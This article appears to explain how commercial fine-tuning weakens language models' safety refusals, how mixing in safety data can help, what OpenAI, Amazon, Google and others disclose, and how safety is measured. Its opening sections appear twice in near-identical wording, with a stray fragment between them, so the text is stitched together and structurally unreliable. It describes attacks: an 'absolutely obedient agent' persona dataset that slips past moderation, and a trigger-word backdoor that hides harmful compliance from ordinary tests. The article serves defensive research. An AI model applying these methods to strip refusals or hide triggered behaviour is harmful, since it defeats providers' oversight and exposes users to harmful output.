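# Mixing a developer's safety data into customer fine-tuning jobs

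## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a relatively small set of examples so that it does a particular job better. A law firm might want contract summaries in its house style, or a shop might want a chatbot that answers complaints the way its best staff do. Several companies have offered fine-tuning as a service for their closed language models, meaning models whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine the output) they don't release. The customer sends examples, and the provider (the company that owns the model) trains a private version on its own servers and sells access to it.

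Fine-tuning can undo some of a model's safety training. Before release, providers train their models to refuse requests for malware, fraud scripts and the like. A customer's examples usually have nothing to do with such requests, but the fine-tuned model may still fulfill requests that the original refused. One remedy, called safety mixing, is for the provider to add its own examples to every customer's job, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. How well this works depends a good deal on why the refusals weakened.

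### Who controls what in a fine-tuning service

To fine-tune a model, according to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file in which each line contains a conversation and the answer the customer would have wanted. The file must have at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then picks a base model and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI returns an identifier for the new model, and the customer sends it requests through the same interface as any other model. OpenAI will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes much the same procedure. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS manages and stores the finished model, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*.

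The weights are the provider's product, and training requires them, so the provider has to run the training code. The customer supplies the data because only the customer has examples of the task. The customer therefore changes the weights without ever holding them, which Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) treats as central to the problem. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, formalizes this division as a threat model in which users choose only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm and its settings and may filter or modify what users upload.

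That division is slightly too strict for the real services. Google Cloud lets customers choose the number of epochs (complete passes over the data), the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights that the job trains) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. But customers still cannot remove the provider's examples from the job, and this is the part of the division that matters most for safety mixing. Someone who fine-tunes a model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama, can leave those examples out.

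### The training itself

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the wanted answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss on an answer is the negative of this sum. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability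 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.1. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Services typically do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or something similar. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they have about 65,000 entries, or 0.4 percent as many. This makes a private model for each customer cheap to train and store. But the model's answers depend on the sum, so even though the original weights don't change, a small addition in the wrong direction can be enough to undo its refusals.

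Providers train models to refuse harmful requests in two main ways. The first is the same supervised training, with harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the target answers. The second uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a separate model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defenses, point out that providers do not repeat this expensive second stage after a customer's job, and so implicitly assume that the refusals will survive. Huang and colleagues argue that redoing the safety training after every job would cost too much and might make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

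### Why refusals erode

The loss is a sum over the customer's $m$ examples. If none of them is a harmful request, no term changes when the model becomes more willing to write a phishing email. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning this way, as training on data with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. The weights that produce good answers to complaints also help produce refusals. A training step that improves those answers may disrupt refusals, and because the loss does not measure the disruption, no later step repairs it. Machine-learning researchers have long called this catastrophic forgetting.

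I think it's worth being careful about how much this explains.

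## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a relatively small set of examples to make it better at a particular job. A law firm might want a model that summarizes contracts in its house style, or a shop might want a chatbot that answers complaints the way its best staff do. Several companies have offered fine-tuning as a service for their closed language models, which are models whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs) are not released. The customer sends examples to the company that owns the model, called the provider, which trains a private version on its own servers and sells access to it.

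Fine-tuning can undo some of the provider's earlier safety training. Before release, providers train their models to refuse requests for malware, fraud scripts and the like. A customer's examples usually have nothing to do with such requests, but the fine-tuned model may still fulfill requests that the original refused. One remedy, called safety mixing, is for the provider to add its own examples to every customer's job, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. How well this works depends a good deal on why the refusals weakened.

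### Who controls what in a fine-tuning service

Customers can fine-tune a model in a few steps. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file with one example per line, each containing a conversation and the answer the customer wants. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then returns an identifier for the new model, and the customer sends it requests through the same interface as any other model. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes much the same procedure. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS manages and stores the finished model, according to AWS's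 *Encryption of custom models*.

The weights are the provider's product, so the provider keeps them and runs the training code. The customer supplies the data, because only the customer has examples of its task. The customer therefore changes the weights without ever holding them. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, formalizes this division as a threat model in which users choose only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm and its settings and may filter or modify what users upload.

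That division is slightly too strict for the real services. Google Cloud lets customers choose the number of epochs (complete passes over the data), the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights that the job trains) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. But customers still cannot remove the provider's examples from the job, which is the part of the division that matters most for safety mixing. Someone who fine-tunes a model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama, can leave those examples out.

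### The training itself

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the wanted answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the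 loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a step in the opposite direction.

Services typically fine-tune models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or a similar method. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they have about 65,000 entries, or 0.4 percent as many. This reduces the cost of training and storing a private model for each customer. It does not protect the model's refusals, because the model's answers depend on the sum $W + BA$, and a small addition in the wrong direction can be enough to undo the refusals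 even though $W$ is unchanged.

Providers train models to refuse in two main ways. One is the same supervised training, with harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the target answers. The other uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a separate model to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defenses, point out that providers do not repeat the expensive human-feedback stage after a customer's job, and so implicitly assume that the refusals will survive. According to Huang and colleagues, redoing the safety training after every job would cost too much and might worsen the model's performance on the task the customer paid for.

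### Why refusals erode

The loss sums over the customer's $m$ examples. If none of them is a harmful request, the loss does not change when the model becomes more likely to write a phishing email on request. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning as training on data like this, with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. The weights that produce good answers to complaints also help produce refusals, so a training step that improves the answers may disturb the refusals. Because the loss does not measure the disturbance, later steps are not directed at repairing it. Machine-learning researchers have long called this catastrophic forgetting.

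The missing term explains why damage goes unrepaired, but not why the model drifts toward compliance or how far. Qi and colleagues suggest a second explanation, the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on a dataset in which every request gets an obliging answer may make the model more obliging in general. For general-purpose instruction data, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

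Huang and colleagues report that training a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B only on SST2, a narrow task of labeling movie-review sentences as positive or negative, hardly raised the harmfulness of its outputs. This seems to be evidence against forgetting as a general explanation, but they also say they favored a low learning rate partly because it kept harmfulness from rising much, which weakens the evidence.

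### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the public fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmful compliance rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model fulfills, counting only responses graded 5.

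| Customer data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

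(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.)

The explicitly harmful examples paired harmful instructions with harmful answers. Training on ten of them cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's prices, and the attack on Llama took five gradient steps. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned more than the ten answers themselves. In Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers interpret this as evidence that the training removed a guardrail from abilities the model already had. They conclude that a fine-tuning service brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one.

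The identity-changing examples contained nothing harmful. They were ten handwritten conversations in which the model took on the persona of an "absolutely obedient agent" and answered innocent requests, such as one for something funny about cats, with a formula of obedience. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. The tests then used the same system prompt and a matching opening phrase, so the table shows compliance under that persona, not in every conversation. Providers still have reason for concern, because a customer who owns the private model can write any system prompt, and the original model's compliance rate under the same system prompt was zero.

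The Alpaca and Dolly rows are the most relevant to honest customers because both datasets are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. A single epoch on either raised the harmful compliance rate several times over. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra epochs did not reliably add any. A provider can therefore reduce the damage by keeping the learning rate low, even without adding safety examples, though Google's multiplier gives customers partial control over that rate. In both models, safety weakened more consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories.

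These numbers come from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI plans to shut down on October 23, 2026, but newer models show the same effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, substantially weakened the safety of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than explicitly harmful data did. Math problems have very little in common with phishing emails, so this result gives some renewed support to the forgetting explanation. Both models are small and have public weights, and the paper also proposes a defense, which looks more useful if safety drops sharply without it.

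In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that purely benign examples can compromise instruction-tuned models. The success of attacks varied greatly between models and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. An attack success rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another, so providers have to test their own models.

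### Putting the missing term back

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that take up tasks one after another, and forgetting is its central problem. One of its standard remedies is replay: while the model trains on the new task, the developer keeps feeding it some examples from the old one, or synthetic stand-ins for them. Safety mixing is replay in which the old task is refusing. Suppose a furniture shop fine-tunes a support chatbot, and one batch holds four examples:

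| Source | Request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | My bookshelf arrived with a panel missing. | An apology and a replacement panel |
| Customer | Can I still change the delivery address? | Instructions for editing the order |
| Customer | Do you sell spare drawer handles? | A yes, with the part number |
| Provider | Write an email that tricks my neighbor into revealing his bank password. | A refusal |

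The loss for this batch is the average of four terms, and the fourth is $-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{phishing request})$. While the model still refuses with high probability, that term is close to zero and has almost no effect on the step. If training on the shop's examples makes refusal less likely, the term grows and later steps counteract the change. The safety share here is 25 percent, chosen to keep the table short. The provider also relies on the model to generalize from the safety data, which cannot contain every request the model should refuse.

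The recipe came from work on a model without prior safety training. As Qi and colleagues recount, Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding harmful requests with refusals to the Alpaca data made Llama-1 safer. Qi and colleagues asked whether the same data would preserve refusals that a model already had, and they suggested that closed services could make it mandatory. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced harmful compliance in every test. With 100 safety examples added to the 100 harmful ones, the harmful compliance rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With 10 added to the 10 identity-changing examples, it fell from 87.3 to 13.0 percent.

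The model fine-tuned on Alpaca improved least. The rate went from 31.8 percent to 21.8 with 250 safety examples, 19.7 with 500 and 22.1 with 1,000. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so even 1,000 safety examples made up only 2 percent of the mixture, against 50 percent in the best runs on the two attacks. These figures therefore don't show that the method works less well on benign data than on harmful data. No mixture brought the model back to where it started. Qi and colleagues expected this because human feedback had shaped the original refusals, and the added data only imitated the results. In that sense, safety mixing uses a substitute for the original training, even when the provider has kept all its records.

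### Accident, carelessness and attack

The survey by Huang and colleagues describes customer data by a single number, the fraction $p$ that is harmful. When $p = 0$, safety training erodes only by accident. The customer's examples do not contradict the safety data, and the provider mainly has to add the safety term missing from the customer's loss. Replay is meant for this situation, where there is the most reason to expect it to work.

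Careless customers upload harmful examples without meaning to. A company that trains on its old chat logs may include abusive replies or dangerous advice that nobody filtered out. Now the two sets of examples give opposite answers to similar requests, and the outcome depends on how many there are of each and how strongly each one counts. Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with $p$ in their Llama-2 tests while accuracy on the customer's task hardly moved, so a customer who checks only the task will see nothing wrong. (Some flawed data also causes emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of examples, which refusals may not address.)

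A deliberate attacker chooses data to defeat whatever safeguards the provider uses, usually to get a model that helps with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues add a less obvious motive. Since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers, an attacker might produce them to get the provider into legal trouble. The fraction $p$ is not much use here, because an attacker can make it look like zero, as the ten conversations with the obedient persona did.

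Safety data can even help an attacker. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended with three trigger words, together with 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. On the ordinary test, the resulting model's harmful compliance rate was 4.2 percent, close to the original model's 1.8 percent. When the trigger words were added to the test requests, the rate was 63.3 percent.

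## What commercial fine-tuning services do now

The public fine-tuning documents of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Amazon don't describe the mandatory safety mixing that Qi and colleagues suggested. Amazon comes closest, with a service that lets customers mix in safety data. OpenAI and Microsoft describe screening the uploads and testing the finished model, and Anthropic refers to a technique that it doesn't explain. Any of these companies could be adding safety examples without saying so.

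### Amazon Nova Forge

Nova Forge lets customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. It became generally available on December 2, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Customers can blend their data with samples from the datasets that Amazon used to fine-tune Nova, according to AWS's developer guide. This is replay in the literal sense. Amazon presents mixing mainly as a way to keep general abilities, and a test summarized in AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) concerned those abilities. But AWS also lists "safety benefits" on its news blog among the things that mixing helps preserve.

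To use mixing, the customer adds a few lines to the job's configuration file. One number sets the percentage of the training mix that comes from the customer, and Nova data fills the remainder. A second set of percentages, which must add up to 100, divides the Nova data among categories such as chat, code and translation. The safety data is in a category called "rai", for responsible AI. If $c$ is the customer's fraction of the mix and $r$ is the fraction of the Nova data that comes from safety categories, then

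$$\text{safety share} = (1 - c) \times r$$

In the sample recipe for Nova 1.0 text models, $c$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.01, so the safety share is 0.5 percent. The Nova 2.0 text recipe adds a second safety category, "reasoning-rai", which raises $r$ to 0.015. The table shows the same calculation for all of the guide's 50/50 recipes and for an example in *Nova Data Mixing*, an AWS page for programmers who start jobs from Python.

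| Sample recipe | Customer data | Safety categories within the Nova data | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text | 50% | 1% + 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 1.0, multimodal | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Nova 2.0, multimodal | 50% | None listed | Close to 0% |
| Python example | 70% | None (code and math only) | 0% |

(The Nova 2.0 multimodal recipe takes 8 percent of its Nova data from a pool of text examples, and some of those may concern safety. If the pool has the same proportions as the Nova 2.0 text recipe, it contributes about 0.06 percent of the whole mix.)

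The sample Nova 2.0 job runs for 100 steps with a batch size of 32, which makes 3,200 examples if each batch holds 32 separate examples. About 24 of them, or 0.75 percent, would be safety examples. Even 2 percent brought only a modest improvement in the Alpaca runs of Qi and colleagues, so 0.75 percent looks low. The comparison is rough because Amazon is replaying its own data, and the chat and instruction-following categories may also contain some refusals. AWS describes the "rai" category only as cases and scenarios about ethics, safety and responsible deployment, so a customer can't tell how many of its examples are refusals.

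The recipes are also only suggestions. A customer can set any Nova category to 0 percent, or skip mixing altogether. Someone who copied the Python example would get a mix of 70 percent their own data, 21 percent math and 9 percent code. That might well protect the model's arithmetic, but it puts no safety term into the loss. (It isn't even clear from Amazon's documents where mixing is available. The Python page restricts it to serverless jobs and excludes HyperPod, Amazon's service for training on a reserved cluster, while the developer guide gives commands for running mixed jobs on HyperPod.)

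AWS advises customers who care only about their task score to start from the finished Nova model and train without mixing in Nova data. This is sensible advice about accuracy on a narrow task, but it leaves out the safety data in jobs where the customer is unlikely to test whether the model complies with harmful requests. AWS advises customers who also want good general performance to mix, and to start from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model that Amazon saved partway through training. It suggests trying mixes with 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent Nova data, although elsewhere in the same guide it recommends a maximum of 50 percent.

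Amazon gives Nova its safety training in the last of four stages, so the earlier checkpoints haven't had any. If a customer follows the advice to start from one of them and uses the sample proportions, a few dozen or a few hundred safety examples have to teach the model to refuse from scratch, whereas ordinary safety mixing only has to preserve refusals the model has already learned.

Some customers prefer a model without safety training. Amazon lets approved customers of two Nova 1.0 models loosen output moderation in areas such as weapons, profanity or malware. A security company might need this to analyze malicious code. AWS recommends that these customers start from a checkpoint without safety training, because it is easier to adapt, and consider adjusting the "rai" percentage to suit their needs. Controls that protect children and privacy stay on.

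Amazon may have a further safeguard in the training itself. AWS says it uses a "robust adaptation method" to minimize changes to the model's safety and fairness protections, but doesn't describe the method. It could be a penalty on drift from the original model, cautious training settings or something else, and nobody outside Amazon can judge it without a description or a measured result. AWS calls safety a shared responsibility and leaves the customer to test the finished application and decide whether it is safe enough. AWS supplies benchmarks for this testing, but the guide has no minimum score that a model must reach.

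The customer needs Amazon's approval to loosen the output filters but can drop the safety data by editing one line. This difference makes some sense if Amazon regards the filters, which are on by default, as its main defense. A filter can block a harmful answer even if the model no longer refuses.

### Claims without a described method

Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. When tuning of the small Claude 3 Haiku model became generally available in November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Anthropic's own announcement, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), has one sentence on safety, which says that the company's fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs." That description would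 fit safety mixing, a penalty on drift, or a low learning rate. Anthropic gives no harmful compliance rates from before and after tuning, so the sentence is best read as a statement of intent.

Google's instructions for tuning Gemini cover the process from uploading a file to testing the finished model, but don't mention added data, screening of uploads or a safety test. The optional evaluation that Google Cloud describes scores qualities the customer chooses, such as fluency. The pricing is a small hint that Google adds no data. Google Cloud calculates training tokens by multiplying the tokens in the customer's dataset by the number of epochs, so Google would have to pay for any hidden examples. Google also offers filters that block harmful output from Gemini, but according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, they don't directly influence the model's behavior.

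A researcher who worried that hidden examples might distort their results asked OpenAI about this and posted part of the reply in a forum comment. According to the reply, OpenAI's fine-tuning service adds no examples or hidden system prompts and trains the model only on the data the customer provides.

This is weak evidence because it is one relayed message, apparently from late 2024 or early 2025, with no indication of who at OpenAI wrote it or what that person had checked. The researcher had asked only about "the fine-tuning API", and took the answer to cover ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o but not the reinforcement fine-tuning that OpenAI was then testing with a few customers. OpenAI could also have changed its practice since. Still, the reply fits the other evidence. OpenAI's guides describe several safeguards in detail, and added data isn't among them. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning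 easily weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so if OpenAI was mixing in safety data then, it didn't help much.

### Screening uploads and testing the finished model

OpenAI introduced screening of customers' training data when it launched GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning. In *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the company said it would pass the data through its moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4 to preserve the model's safety features. By the time of *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI was also running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitoring how customers used them.

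According to a customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for about 47 minutes, and then began evaluating it against the company's usage policies. One of the evaluations, named "refusals_v3", hit an internal error, and the job failed.

OpenAI says the test it runs after training covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

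Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes a similar pair of checks on its Azure service. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and checks for the same four harms. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. The four categories don't include malware or fraud, which were among those where Qi and colleagues found that safety weakened most consistently. A model could therefore lose some of its refusals in those areas and still pass the check after training.

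Screening uploads helps against customers who upload harmful examples, whether carelessly or on purpose. It can't help when a furniture shop's harmless chat logs weaken the model's refusals, because the logs contain nothing harmful to find. Testing the model after training can catch this, but only after the customer has spent time on the job, and it doesn't repair the model. Mixing in safety data during training should reduce the number of models that fail the test. A provider that already runs the test could add mixing and keep both the screen and the test.

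OpenAI leaves the repair, and in effect the safety mixing, to the customer. It suggests using the failed categories to decide what to retrain, and its published rules for model behavior to find where to add training data. The screening of uploaded files may make this difficult. A user in the same forum thread complained that it can reject a file for containing harmful requests paired with refusals. This is one person's account, but it is plausible because half of every safety example is a harmful request. A provider can avoid this problem by adding the safety examples itself after the screening.

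Customers also complain that they can't tell why a job failed. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting and found nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had almost the same experience and asked whether there was a hidden threshold. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, an Azure customer objected that Microsoft's service didn't identify the offending rows. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a dataset that had passed the post-training safety test and then failed it with the same settings. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

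Customers rarely post on a forum when their job goes through, so these cases can't show how often the checks go wrong. They do show that existing safeguards cause problems for honest customers. Mixing may affect task scores and over-refusal, and a fair comparison would weigh those effects against the problems that existing safeguards cause.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

The provider with the most detailed published safeguards is leaving the business. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

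| Date | Who can no longer start a job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week.

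OpenAI's stated reasons for the shutdown don't include safety. In an email to developers, quoted in Sawers's *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026), the company wrote that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. Sawers noted that Google and Amazon still offered managed tuning of Gemini and Claude, and Microsoft (2026) was publishing fine-tuning tutorials in February. Commercial fine-tuning is therefore not about to disappear, but companies that have published less about how they protect refusals will provide more of it.

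### Whether to tell customers what is in the mix

A provider that mixed safety data into every job would have to decide how much to disclose. Customers have a practical reason to be told, because they have to deal with how the model behaves. Suppose a kitchenware shop's chatbot starts refusing questions about sharpening knives. If the shop doesn't know that a tenth of the training examples were refusals, it may spend days searching its own data for the cause. Amazon expects customers to take responsibility for testing their models, which is hard to do well without knowing what data went into them. Researchers also need to know, as the question to OpenAI shows. An experiment on how a dataset changes a model gives misleading results if the provider has added a second dataset without saying so.

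Outsiders could also test a claim like "we add 5 percent safety data, and here is the harmful compliance rate before and after," whereas "we preserve safety" is very hard to evaluate.

However, an attacker who knows the safety data can design training examples to circumvent it. The safety data may also be commercially valuable, and the full set would show competitors and attackers in some detail what the model refuses. Customers who learn of the added data may ask to have it removed or blame it for disappointing results.

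Most of these objections are to publishing the examples. They apply much less to disclosing that mixing takes place, roughly how large the safety share is and what kinds of requests it covers. Amazon already publishes its categories and sample percentages without releasing the data, so partial disclosure is workable. Keeping the mixing itself secret mostly leaves honest customers uninformed, since a serious attacker would probably assume that some takes place.

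A provider can disclose that it mixes in safety data without letting customers opt out, although some customers have a good case for opting out. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate forum comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, and reported that accuracy rose from 81.5 to 99.6 percent. A moderation model has to label threats, so it is useless if the added data teaches it to refuse whenever it sees one. The provider might solve this by including examples in which the model correctly labels harmful text, but it can't anticipate every case like this.

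When a customer wants Amazon to loosen its output filters, the customer explains the business need and Amazon decides. The same procedure could handle the remaining cases for safety data. It would let the malware analyst fine-tune without that data, and it would prevent anyone from removing the data just by copying the wrong sample recipe.

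## Measuring safety before and after a fine-tune

To find out whether safety mixing helped, a provider has to give the same tests to three models: the original, one tuned on the customer data alone, and one tuned on the mix. Harmful compliance rates from before and after a fine-tuning job can only show whether the model became less safe. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs by Qi and colleagues, training on Alpaca alone raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. With 500 safety examples added, it rose only to 19.7 percent, so mixing prevented a bit less than half of the increase. Someone who compared only the original and mixed models might conclude that the safety data had more than tripled the rate.

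The two tuned models should differ only in the safety data. However, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that a larger dataset means more training steps if the batch size and number of epochs stay the same. A 5 percent safety share hardly changes the number of steps, but a 50 percent share doubles it. Training settings also matter, because a researcher can make almost any defense look safe by barely training the model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* first choosing the settings that give the best task performance, as a customer would, and then comparing safety.

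### The three measures and their test sets

The harmful compliance rate depends on what counts as fulfilling a request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfillment if it has substantial content that directly helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins "Sure, here is" but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

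The over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless test requests that the model refuses. These requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, usually resemble harmful ones. The task score is the model's performance on examples of the customer's task that the provider kept out of training.

| Test set | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance | 440 instructions, 10 in each of 44 categories, such as a request for an anonymous death threat |
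| AdvBench | Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, all phrased as instructions |
| BeaverTails-Eval | Harmful compliance | 700 unsafe prompts in 14 categories |
| HarmBench | Harmful compliance | 400 harmful requests, sorted by topic |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast |
| GSM8K | Task score | Grade-school math word problems |
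| ARC | Task score | Multiple-choice science questions |
| BoolQ | Task score | Yes/no questions about a passage |

A model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero, so a low rate means little without an over-refusal test. The test is especially important for safety mixing, because the typical examples all teach the model to refuse. Li and colleagues count both harmful compliance and over-refusal as drift from the original safety policy. None of these measures covers honesty or deference (the disposition to accept correction and shutdown), which need separate tests.

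Task scores are easy to compute when a program can extract the final answer and check it. A furniture shop's chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so a person or another language model has to grade its replies. Model graders can be easy to fool. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers containing only punctuation as correct up to 35 percent of the time.

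### How automated judges go wrong

A safety test produces hundreds of answers per model, so researchers usually automate the judging. The simplest method is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers also use classifiers, which are models trained to label answers as safe or unsafe, and general language models given written grading instructions.

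Xie and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well judges of all three kinds agreed with human labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because about 70 percent of the labeled answers were refusals, so a judge that called every answer a refusal would be right about 70 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

| Judge | Kappa |
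|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with grading instructions | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, also told to reason step by step | 0.75 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier | 0.39 |
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |

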